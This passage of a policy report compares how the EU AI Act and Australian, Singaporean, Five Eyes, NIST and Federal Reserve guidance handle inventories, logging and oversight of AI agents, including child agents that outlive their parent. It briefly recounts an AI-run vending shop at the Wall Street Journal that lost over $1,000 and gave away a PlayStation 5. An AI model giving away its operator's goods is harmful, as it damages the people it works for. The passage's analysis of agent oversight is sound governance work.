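The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of most high-risk systems in the areas it lists to register them in an EU database. Providers of high-risk systems must also make them log events automatically and, where applicable, document how they interact with other AI systems. This documentation duty comes closest to requiring a map of the links between agents. But these duties apply to systems rather than individual agents, so the insurer's three permanent agents and four kinds of child agent could count as one system with one database entry. The Act has no specific provision for agents created during a run.

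Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents undermine three premises of the Act: that a system has clear boundaries at deployment, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility can be divided among clearly defined roles. An agent that creates other agents during a run changes the system's boundaries after any advance assessment.

In their opening example, Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, and Claude lost money. A later version, with newer models, better oversight tools and a second agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. This is an anecdote about a small shop, but it shows that the risks can be unstable and that a good result with one group of users may not carry over to another.

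The most important premise for the repair chain is that responsibility is divided. The Act assigns duties to model providers, system providers and deployers. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing gaps in what each of these parties knows, and that duties based on disclosure by providers don't solve the problem of fragmented responsibility. In the repair example, even if the parts company's supplier told the company everything it should, the insurer would still know nothing about C.

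Enforcement may be fragmented too. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, and Gardhouse and colleagues expect agents to make it less clear which body is responsible for what and to delay action. They also argue that occasional checks don't give regulators the tools to oversee agents or to intervene when necessary.

These criticisms are legal analysis that can't yet be tested against enforcement, because the high-risk duties don't apply yet. Regulators might also close part of the gap through interpretation, for example by treating the creation of a child agent as an event that a high-risk system has to log. That would improve the record within one system but would not connect the records of three companies.

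### Guidance outside the EU

The framework by Reid and colleagues is semi-official. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned and published it in August 2026, with a disclaimer that it doesn't commit the government to any course of action. It directly covers relationships between agents, with advice on identifying individual sub-agents, giving overseers a graph of how information flows between agents, and stopping child agents when their parent stops.

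Reid and colleagues refer readers to two other official texts for advice on governing single agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* the same year with partners from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

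Reid and colleagues list Singapore's framework as single-agent guidance, but they also cite it for measures that would help map relationships among agents. One is to tag each piece of data or instruction with its origin and keep the tag through every handoff, so that investigators can find the source of a compromise. Another is for organisations to jointly map the data that passes between them. In the repair chain, the insurer could learn about the parts company this way before anything went wrong.

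In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on agent identity. NIST develops standards but doesn't regulate companies, so the insurer would have to follow its work only if a law or contract required it. SR 26-2, a 2026 Federal Reserve supervisory letter on model risk, excludes agentic AI, so a bank could follow it in full without listing a single agent. Narayanan and Nagaraj's method, which builds on banks' model inventories, therefore goes beyond this guidance.

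| Text | Binding or voluntary | Legal duty to list agents | Legal duty to record links | Short-lived agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Only registration of high-risk systems | Only documentation of a high-risk system's interactions with other AI systems | No specific provision |
| Australian framework (Reid and colleagues) | Voluntary | None | None; recommends logs and a graph | Covered, including children that outlive their parent |
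| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | None | None | Not established |
| Five Eyes guidance | Voluntary | None | None | Not established |
| NIST's work on agent identity | Voluntary | None | None | Not established |
| SR 26-2 | Supervisory guidance | None; agentic AI is out of scope | None; agentic AI is out of scope | Out of scope |

"None" means there is no legal duty, though voluntary guidance may still recommend a list or a map. A company that follows the Singapore or Five Eyes guidance should check the current text for advice on agents created during a run. In the repair chain, the insurer's strongest tool is its contract with the repair network, which can require signed quotes, shared identifiers and quick warnings even if none of these texts requires them.
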